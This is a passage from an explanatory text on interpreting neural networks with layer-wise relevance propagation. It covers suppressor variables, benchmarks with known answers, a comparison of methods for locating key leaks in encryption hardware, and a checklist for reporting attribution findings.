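| Best accuracy from this input alone | 69% | 50% |
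| Correlation with the network's output | 0.45 | 0 |

The network is always right when it has both inputs. Setting x₂ to zero lowers its accuracy to 69%, so a deletion test confirms that x₂ matters, even though a classifier that sees only x₂ can do no better than chance.

#### The objection

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard this as a basic failure of attribution methods. They propose that a method should mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. LRP doesn't meet it, and neither do gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and many versions of Shapley values. Deletion tests have the same weakness, since marking a suppressor improves a method's score.

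Suppressors don't require the exact cancellation in the example. Suppose both inputs contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only x₁ also contains the signal. The best linear model subtracts the part of the noise in x₁ that x₂ predicts, so the weight of x₂ relative to that of x₁ is −c · s₁/s₂. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this ratio is −1.01, so the weight of the uninformative input is slightly larger in magnitude.

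Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure changes with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees relevance on age might wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor, or reject a sound model because age is known to be unrelated to the disease. In images, lighting and weather can act as suppressors, as age does here.

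#### The reply

The network does use x₂. Its output contains the term −x₂, and a developer who removed x₂ from the data because it is unrelated to the target would make the model less accurate. LRP divides a function's output among its inputs, and for this function the map is correct. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they argue that users need to know more, including what role a feature plays in the data and why the model uses it.

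They also question what it means to use a feature. If the noise n rises by one unit, x₁ and x₂ both rise by one and the output stays the same, because the network uses x₂ to cancel the noise. A deletion test changes x₂ but not x₁, which never happens in the data, so the drop in accuracy is a response to an unrealistic input.

The objection therefore shows that we cannot infer from a feature's relevance that the feature carries information about the target. A better propagation rule would not fix this, because the relevance already describes the function accurately. The objection does not affect claims about a feature's contribution to the output, but a user who claims that the network relies on a feature has to say what it relies on the feature for. For example, if a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence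 of sex from another input, and the map looks the same in both cases.

#### How to recognise a suppressor

The last two rows of the table suggest a simple check for suppressors, which have high relevance but no correlation with the target or with the output of a good model. For linear models, Haufe and colleagues recommend the Pattern method, which relates the model to each input separately and correctly rejects the suppressors in their examples. Newer versions extend it to nonlinear models.

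A confounder, by contrast, influences both an input and the target, so it is correlated with the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that attribution methods don't distinguish confounders from suppressors. The user needs to know how the data arose to decide whether a highlighted feature is a confounder or a suppressor.

### Tests with known answers

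Nobody knows the correct map for real data, so researchers also build datasets in which they decide where the information is. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) introduced a benchmark in which a feature counts as important only if it is statistically related to the target. Many popular attribution methods performed poorly when suppressors were present. Other benchmarks described by Haufe and colleagues add artificial lesions to brain scans or change the colour of chosen parts of objects. One controlled study found that attribution methods tended to highlight visually striking features, whether these were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training data.

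Such datasets show where the information is, but the network may have learned to use only part of it, so testing what it relies on takes another step. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers in which researchers insert known shortcuts, such as a particular word that gives away the class, and check that the trained model uses them. After confirming this, they test whether an attribution method ranks the shortcut words near the top. The Lorenz-63 study had a further safeguard, because its reference came from equations and the network reproduced their forecasts almost perfectly.

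Comparing maps with boxes that people draw around objects is a weaker test, because a correct map for the classifier that used the source tag would highlight the tag and score badly.

#### Locating leaks in encryption hardware

Gammell and colleagues include LRP in a test on time series. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, and an attacker can train a network to work out parts of a secret key from recordings of these variations. The chip's designers want to know which time steps reveal the key. Every recording starts at the same point in the encryption, so one ranking of time steps for the whole dataset makes sense.

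Gammell and colleagues began with artificial data. Each sample has a secret bit Y and several random bits M. For every M, the network receives two noisy features, one for M and one for a bit that is 1 only if Y and M differ. Neither feature alone gives any information about Y, but together they reveal it. Another feature is pure noise, and a good method should rank it last. Existing attribution methods succeeded with few pairs but failed with many, because each pair added little to what the others revealed. The paper's method, adversarial leakage localization (ALL), handled up to 64 times as many pairs as the best existing method. It trains an attacking network together with a defender that hides time steps at random. The defender can hide only so much, so it learns to hide the most revealing steps most often.

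The artificial data also show a gap in the statistical association property. Neither member of a pair is associated with Y on its own, so a method that marks them violates the property, even though they are the only features that reveal the secret. Gammell and colleagues instead count a step as leaking if it adds information when combined with other steps. By this definition, the suppressor x₂ would also count as a leak, because someone who knows x₁ learns more about the signal from x₂. One benchmark can therefore score a marked input as correct while another scores it as an error.

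#### Results on real recordings

The main comparison used six public datasets of power and radiation measurements. For LRP, Gammell and colleagues trained a ReLU network on each dataset and averaged the importance of each time step over the samples. They compared the resulting ranking with a reference based on knowledge of the chip's internal variables. In another test, they hid all but the highest-ranked steps from an attacking network and recorded where it ranked the correct secret value, with 1 being perfect. They averaged this rank over different numbers of visible steps.

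| Dataset | Agreement with reference, LRP | Agreement, window occlusion | Agreement, ALL | Rank of secret from top steps, LRP | Rank, ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCADv1-f | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 108.5 | 107.3 |
| ASCADv1-r | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 96.8 | 104 |
| DPAv4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| AES-HD | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 125.6 | 125.5 |
| OTiAiT | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
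| OTP | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.013 | 1.014 |

LRP's scores were identical to those of input × gradient in every reported comparison, as expected from their equivalence in ReLU networks with LRP-0 or a small ε. Single-step occlusion gave the same agreement with the reference. Occluding windows of several steps raised the agreement in all six datasets. This is consistent with neighbouring steps being redundant, although windows also blur the result and don't help if the redundant steps are far apart.

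On ASCADv1-r, LRP's ranking agreed with the reference much less than ALL's did (0.25 against 0.60), but its top steps were more useful to the attacking network than ALL's. LRP found enough leaking steps to attack the chip but missed many others, so a designer who protected only the steps with high relevance would leave the others exposed. The reverse test, which keeps only the lowest-ranked steps, is better at detecting such omissions. On DPAv4, the steps that LRP ranked lowest revealed more about the secret than those that ALL ranked lowest (average ranks of 121.9 and 125, respectively).

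The comparison somewhat favours ALL because Gammell and colleagues chose its settings by hiding inputs from a trained network, which resembles two of their tests, but tuned the networks behind LRP only for accurate predictions. The reference may also be incomplete. For ASCADv1-f, later researchers found leaking variables that the original analysis had missed.

### What a report of an LRP finding should state

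Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods, noting that it is not an agreed standard. For methods such as LRP, they treat the model and output, the features, the mathematical properties and the propagation rule as the essential specification, and the last three items as evidence. The table adapts the list to LRP and fills it in for the example network at (3, 2).

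| Item | What to state for LRP | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Network, training data, sample, and the score or probability explained | Example network, score y, sample (3, 2) |
| 2. Features and display | Pixels, time steps or groups; signs, rescaling and smoothing | x₁ and x₂, signed, not rescaled |
| 3. Reference point | How the inputs were scaled and what zero represents | Zero, no scaling |
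| 4. Meaning of absence | Replacement values in deletion tests | Zero |
| 5. Path or sampling | Nothing for a single map; the choice of samples for an average | Not applicable |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Rule and parameters for each layer; relevance lost to biases and ε | LRP-0 in both layers; no loss, total 5 |
| 7. Approximation and chance | Number of samples, random seeds, uncertainty | Exact calculation |
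| 8. Randomisation check | How the map changes when the weights or training labels change | With output weights (1, −1) instead of (1, 1), the map becomes (9, −6) |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | A deletion curve with a random baseline; the change in the map near the sample | 5, 4, 0 against 5, 5, 0; a shift of up to 0.4 changes the map by the same distance |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Problems likely in this setting | Map jumps where h₂ switches off; deleting x₁ lowers the output by 1, not 3 |

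The example replaces one set of output weights with another. This is enough for a network this small, but a deep network needs the full randomisation check.

If the finding concerns more than one sample, the report should also state whether the claim is that the network relies on the feature or that the feature carries information about the target. For a claim about reliance, it should give the deletion results for a single ranking and for separate rankings, the number of independent samples and the number of trained networks. For a claim about information, it should show how the feature relates to the target in held-out data, both alone and in combination with other features. "The network focuses on the left temporal lobe" meets none of these requirements. A reader can check a more specific statement, such as "replacing the left temporal lobe with its average over all patients lowered accuracy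 from 85% to 70% in 200 new patients, and replacing other regions of the same size lowered it to 82%".
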